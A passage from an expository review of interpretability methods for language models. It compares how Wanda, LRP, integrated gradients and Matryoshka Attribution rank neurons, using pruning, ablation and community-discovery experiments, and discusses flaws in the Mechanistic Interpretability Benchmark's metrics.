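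The methods can rank differently when fewer rows are removed. In Gemma, removing the lowest-scoring 10% of rows by Wanda or mean activation left perplexity at 19.0, while using LRP raised it to 36 and integrated gradients to 57. Gemma evidently doesn't need the rows that the two non-gradient methods scored lowest for this text, but both methods failed badly further up the ranking.

### Rankings that run in opposite directions

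The weight-based scores did worse partly because they were often high for rows that attribution ranked low. Spearman's correlation compares two rankings, with 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse. In Llama 3.1 8B, Wanda's correlation was −0.43 with LRP and −0.58 with integrated gradients. Wanda also failed in Qwen3-8B, where these correlations were only −0.06 and −0.26, so a score can fail without reversing the attribution ranking.

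LRP and integrated gradients score rows in early and middle layers highest, whereas weight size and Wanda give higher scores to rows closer to the output. Removing Wanda's lowest-ranked rows therefore takes more from the early layers, and the resulting errors pass through the rest of the network.

Wanda may have done worse partly because all rows were put into one ranking. Eswar and colleagues adapted Wanda to score rows by summing over each row's inputs. In Llama 3.1 8B, rows of the down projection have 14,336 inputs and all other rows have 4,096, so down projection rows score higher merely because they are longer. Attribution scores, by contrast, all estimate an effect on the same final loss, wherever the row is. Comparing rows only within the same matrix would be a fairer test of Wanda.

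These results also illustrate why agreement between methods is a poor test of correctness. In the attention blocks of Llama 3.1 8B, the lists of removable rows from Wanda and mean activation had an overlap of 0.91, compared with only 0.50 for LRP and integrated gradients. Ranking the five basic scores by AvgOverlap, calculated without the random and combined scores, would have put Wanda first (0.42), followed by mean activation (0.41), weight size (0.35), integrated gradients (0.20) and LRP (0.15).

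Repeatability is also a poor guide to whether a method finds the neurons that matter. Eswar and colleagues computed the scores from 8 passages instead of 128, and the two versions of Wanda's ranking had a correlation of 0.9998, compared with 0.965 for integrated gradients and 0.913 for LRP. Weights are the same for every text, so a score that depends heavily on them will be stable whether or not it is right.

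### What the layer-matched controls show

Eswar and colleagues compared the attribution methods with random rows from the same layers in two models. The table gives perplexity after removing the lowest 30% of rows.

| Rows removed | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| chosen by integrated gradients | 98 | 229 |
| random, same layers as integrated gradients | 1,301 | 3,239 |
| chosen by LRP | 830 | 724 |
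| random, same layers as LRP | 459 | 649 |
| random, any layer | 762,000 | 7.2 million |

Integrated gradients clearly pass this test, but LRP fails it in both models. Removing random rows from the layers LRP selected did only slightly less damage than removing the rows it selected. LRP's large advantage over ordinary random removal therefore came from its selection of layers.

In Llama 3.1 8B, about 70% of the improvement from integrated gradients also came from choosing the right layers. The average loss per token, which is the logarithm of perplexity, was 13.5 with random rows from any layer, 7.2 with random rows from the layers that integrated gradients chose, and 4.6 with the rows that it chose.

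Eswar and colleagues conclude that depth alone does not explain the advantage of attribution, but they compare both controls with the averaged ranking's perplexity of 66, which hides LRP's failure. In another control, they shuffled the integrated-gradients ranks and averaged them with LRP's ranks. This lowered perplexity from 830 with LRP alone to 119 in Llama, and from 724 to 276 in Qwen. Since adding noise improved LRP's ranking, some of the rows that LRP ranked lowest must have been important.

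Agreement between methods was more useful when both had some causal basis. Removing only the rows that both LRP and integrated gradients ranked in their lowest 30% raised Llama 3.1 8B's perplexity only from 10.6 to 10.7. This shared set is smaller than the others. About two thirds of the rows in the averaged selection were in both lists, which suggests that the shared set contains around 20% of all rows. But removing 20% of rows by the averaged ranking raised perplexity to 30, so the shared set still looks better.

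Set size matters more for their claim that disagreement between methods contains a useful signal. They based this on finding that removing the rows that only LRP put in the lowest 30% gave a perplexity of 28, better than the averaged ranking's 66. But unless they topped up the set, it has only about 10% of the rows, and removing 10% by the averaged ranking gave a lower perplexity of 16.

### Which attribution method comes first?

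Whether LRP or integrated gradients works better depends on the model, even within the Llama family. After the lowest 30% were removed, LRP was better in the two smaller Llama models, and integrated gradients were better in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen and Gemma.

The order of the methods changes when the highest-ranked 30% are removed. LRP then did more damage than integrated gradients in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen, but less in Gemma, where perplexity was 2.4 million for LRP and $10^{14}$ for integrated gradients. All of these values are worse than uniform guessing, so the differences mean little. Such large values also make the audit's summary measure, the validity gap, hard to interpret. The gap is the perplexity after removing the highest-ranked rows minus the perplexity after removing the lowest-ranked ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, it was 1.4 million for integrated gradients and 976,000 for weight size, although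 removing the low-ranked rows gave a perplexity of 98 for integrated gradients and over a million for weight size.

Perplexity also resembles what the attribution methods measure, since they differentiate the loss on the next token and perplexity is a function of that loss. Integrated gradients used a zero baseline, which matches the intervention of setting rows to zero. This match is reasonable for predicting what zeroing will do, but it gives the method an advantage that it may not have in other tests. When Eswar and colleagues computed the scores for Llama 3.1 8B on general web text instead of Wikipedia, perplexity after removal by integrated gradients rose from 98 to 206, which was still far lower than with any score based on weights or activations.

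### Eight scores for finding groups of neurons

The audit ranks rows of weight matrices, so it scores a hidden neuron's two incoming vectors separately, and a third of the rows in Llama 3.1 8B belong to no hidden neuron. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) looked for small groups of hidden feed-forward neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that the model uses repeatedly for the same kind of prediction. They did not want to choose the predictions in advance.

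For each prompt, they scored the neurons at the last token by

$$\left| a_i\,\frac{\partial \log p(\hat y)}{\partial a_i} \right|$$

where $\hat y$ is the model's most likely next token. This is gradient times activation without its sign. They kept the top five neurons in each layer and linked neurons that appeared together more often than their separate frequencies would predict. An algorithm then divided the resulting network into tightly connected groups, or communities, of at most 128 neurons.

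They tested the communities on new prompts with three interventions, all of them zero ablations at the last token. The tests apply to some set of layers that contain members of the community, and they measure the change in the model's predictions by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_w p(w) \log \frac{p(w)}{q(w)}$$

Here $p$ is the original distribution over next tokens and $q$ is the altered one. If the model originally gave one token nearly all the probability, the divergence is about 0.7 when that token's probability falls to 50% and about 0.2 when it falls to 82%.

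- Removing the community must change the predictions by at least 0.7.
- Removing all the feed-forward neurons in those layers must also change them by at least 0.7.
- Keeping the community and removing the other feed-forward neurons in those layers must change them by at most 0.2.

The second condition is needed because any group of neurons would pass the third test if the layers had no effect on a prediction. In the second and third tests, Shilov and colleagues also kept a few "always on" neurons, which had been among the top-scoring neurons on more than 20% of prompts.

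Coverage is the share of prompts for which at least one community passes all three tests in the same set of layers. One layer is enough, so a covered prompt is only partly explained. With communities from ten million prompts, coverage was 10.3%. It fell to 8.7% when the same community had to pass in at least four layers together, and to 3.3% for at least twelve.

To compare scoring methods, they repeated the search on one million prompts with each of eight scores and measured coverage on the same 852,263 prompts each time.

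| Score used to pick the top five neurons per layer | Coverage |
|---|---|
| activation × gradient of the top token's log probability | 9.94% |
| standardised activation × the same gradient | 9.04% |
| activation × gradient of the log probability of the token that actually came next | 8.88% |
| activation × gradient of the margin between the top two tokens | 8.74% |
| gradient alone | 6.31% |
| activation × length of the output vector | 2.74% |
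| activation alone | 2.72% |
| standardised activation | 2.53% |
| shuffled communities | 2.91% |

Every score that used a gradient had at least twice the coverage of every score that didn't. Multiplying the gradient by the activation raised coverage from 6.31% to 9.94%, while the choice of which quantity to differentiate mattered much less. Weighting the activation by the length of the output vector hardly helped. Scores that ignored the predicted token also failed in Yu and Ananiadou's comparison of eight static scores.

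The shuffled control is stricter than a set of random neurons. Shilov and colleagues swapped neurons within each layer among the successful communities from the best score. Each community kept its size and layers, and each neuron appeared as often as before. The control's 2.91% is therefore the result for well-chosen neurons in the wrong groups. The three activation-only scores did no better than this control.

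Coverage, however, depends on the whole procedure, not just the score. A neuron that fires strongly on most text would often make an activation-based list, but listing it would do little to identify which neurons work together on a particular prediction. Activation might do better with a different grouping method. The comparison also leaves out integrated gradients, LRP and individual ablation, so it supports using a gradient but doesn't show which gradient method is best.

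A separate check used neurons already connected with arithmetic, including 28 in layer 18 that Feucht and colleagues (2026) had found to take part in addition. The 40 neurons with the highest average score on addition prompts included 17 of these 28, compared with about 0.08 expected by chance. For questions about weekdays, the top 40 included 14 of the 15 known neurons. The known neurons had been selected by a different method, which looked for output vectors aligned with a learned arithmetic subspace, so the check also partly tests whether the two methods agree.

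One of the communities shows why the choice of intervention matters. Its six neurons, spread over six layers, promote words that begin with a vowel when the previous word is "an". On randomly chosen prompts ending in "an", removing them caused a median divergence of 4.99. Keeping them and four "always on" neurons, while removing the rest of the 86,016 neurons in those layers, caused a median divergence of only 0.053.

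Shilov and colleagues then tested every subset of the six on 100 prompts, with the other neurons in those layers still switched off. The average divergence was 0.06 with all six in place and between 0.06 and 0.07 with any one removed. Removing all six raised it to 4.56. A ranking based on single ablations in this setting would give each neuron a score near zero. Gradient scores might be low for the same reason, but the search keeps the top five neurons in every layer however small their scores, so it can still find redundant neurons. Not all communities are redundant. In one that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

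### Training a ranking

Matryoshka Attribution trains its ranking of neurons directly on interventions that keep sets of neurons. Ranking neurons by the estimated effect of each one doesn't ensure that the top-scoring ones work well together. Arora and colleagues named the method after Russian dolls because its selections are nested, so the best 100 components include the best 10.

Each component $i$ has a score $s_i$, which starts at zero. At every training step, the method draws a pair of inputs, such as a sentence with a plural subject and one with a singular subject, and a random number $k$ of components to keep. It turns the scores into weights between 0 and 1,

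$$\alpha_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_i + c_k)}}$$

and chooses the constant $c_k$ so that the weights add up to $k$. Each component then takes the value

$$\alpha_i\, a_i + (1 - \alpha_i)\,\tilde a_i$$

where $a_i$ is the value it computes in the altered run and $\tilde a_i$ is its value on the contrasting input. The method measures how well the model still gives the original answer, and a backward pass shows how to adjust all the scores to improve it. The model's own weights stay fixed.

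Suppose three neurons have scores of 2, 0 and −2. For $k = 1$, the constant is about −1.11 and the weights are 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04. For $k = 2$, the constant is about 1.11 and the weights are 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29. Every weight rises with $k$, which makes the selections nested. At the end, the researcher can discard the weights and keep any number of neurons from the top of the list.

Earlier methods that learn masks usually add a penalty to control how many components remain, and they require a new training run for each size. In one comparison, training masks for a range of sizes took about 50 times as much computation as Matryoshka Attribution and gave worse results.

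The method is closely related to integrated gradients. Before the first update, all $N$ scores are zero, so every component has the same weight $t = k/N$. All of them therefore sit the same fraction of the way from their contrasting values to their original ones. Let $e_i(t)$ be the gradient at that point times the component's difference from its contrasting value. The first update changes $s_i$ in proportion to

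$$t(1-t)\,\big(e_i(t) - \bar e(t)\big)$$

where $\bar e(t)$ is the average over all components. Since $k$ is random, the expected update is an average over $t$:

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta s_i] \propto \int_0^1 t(1-t)\,\big(e_i(t) - \bar e(t)\big)\,dt$$

Integrated gradients average $e_i(t)$ with equal weight along the path, whereas this method gives more weight to the middle, with a factor of 0.25 at the halfway point and 0.09 at 10% or 90%. Subtracting the average shifts all the scores equally, so the ranking doesn't change. After one step of ordinary gradient descent, the method should therefore give a reweighted version of the integrated-gradients ranking.

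Later steps move the model further from its original values. Components with higher scores stay closer to their original values than the others, so the method measures gradients in a model where the seemingly unimportant parts are already partly replaced. This is closer to how a researcher will use the ranking.

The choice of optimiser can change this relationship. With Adam, a common optimiser, and its usual settings, the first update depends only on whether a component's effect is above or below average. When they ranked neurons, Arora and colleagues changed one of Adam's constants so that the size of the difference would also affect the update.

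### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Arora and colleagues tested the method on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), a public set of tests from 2025. Its circuit track has 12 pairs of a model and a task. The four models range from GPT-2 Small to Llama 3.1 8B, and the tasks include arithmetic, multiple-choice questions and naming the person who receives an object. For each ranking, the benchmark keeps between 0.1% and 100% of the components, gives the others their values from a contrasting input, and measures how much of the logit difference remains, which is called faithfulness. The main score, CPR, is the area under the faithfulness curve.

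On the benchmark's hidden test set, Matryoshka Attribution scored 5.6 on average, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. Its lead ranged from 46% to 343% across the combinations. These results are for edges, which are connections between whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks, so they don't show how well the method ranks individual neurons.

A score of 5.6 also overstates how good the circuits are. If circuits of every size reproduced the model's logit difference exactly, CPR would be about 1. Circuits can score higher because models contain components that work against the correct answer, and leaving those out makes the logit difference larger than in the full model. This raises CPR, even though a circuit that produces five times the normal logit difference is a poor description of what the model does.

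Arora and colleagues point out two flaws in the metric. Since the logit difference has no upper limit, very high faithfulness at some circuit sizes can offset values below 1 at others. A faithfulness of 0.2 at one size and 9.8 at another would average 5. The area also gives little weight to small circuits, which are usually the ones of interest. Circuits with up to 10% of the components account for a tenth of the range, while those with 50% to 100% account for half. A random ranking with zero faithfulness until half of the components were included would still score about 0.25, because faithfulness has to rise to 1 once all of them are included.

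They therefore added a score called compactness. For each circuit size, they measured the share of examples in which the original answer had a higher logit than the contrasting one. They then averaged these shares across sizes on a logarithmic scale, so that going from 10 to 100 components counts as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. Exaggerated logit differences cannot raise this score, because each example counts only as right or wrong.

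They also extended the benchmark to single neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, with four subject-verb agreement tasks and four arithmetic tasks. They counted a neuron separately at each token, as in the earlier work on grammar circuits. They ran further tests on neurons together with attention heads, and on sparse-autoencoder features. Matryoshka Attribution had the highest CPR for every type of component. It was ahead of integrated gradients on compactness for some types and close behind for others. Choosing small values of $k$ more often during training put it ahead on compactness but lowered its CPR. Integrated gradients therefore remain a close competitor for finding a small set of neurons.

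When whole components were ranked, the gradient methods that did badly on the benchmark disagreed with Matryoshka Attribution mainly about feed-forward blocks, and much less about attention heads. The stronger methods, including activation patching and a version of LRP adapted to attention, gave rankings similar to Matryoshka Attribution's. This suggests that simpler gradient methods go wrong mainly on feed-forward blocks. These blocks contain the neurons, so a method that ranks attention heads well may still rank neurons badly.

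Matryoshka Attribution has an advantage over most of the other methods here because its training closely resembles the test. Both training and testing replace low-ranked components with values from a contrasting input and measure whether the model keeps its original answer. The test uses new examples, so the method cannot succeed by memorising, but a high score is still most relevant to researchers who plan to use the same intervention. Transfer between tasks is more independent evidence. In Llama 3.1 8B, rankings of whole components often carried over between related tasks, such as subtraction, addition and questions about months. The same two attention heads also ranked high in all three of these tasks.
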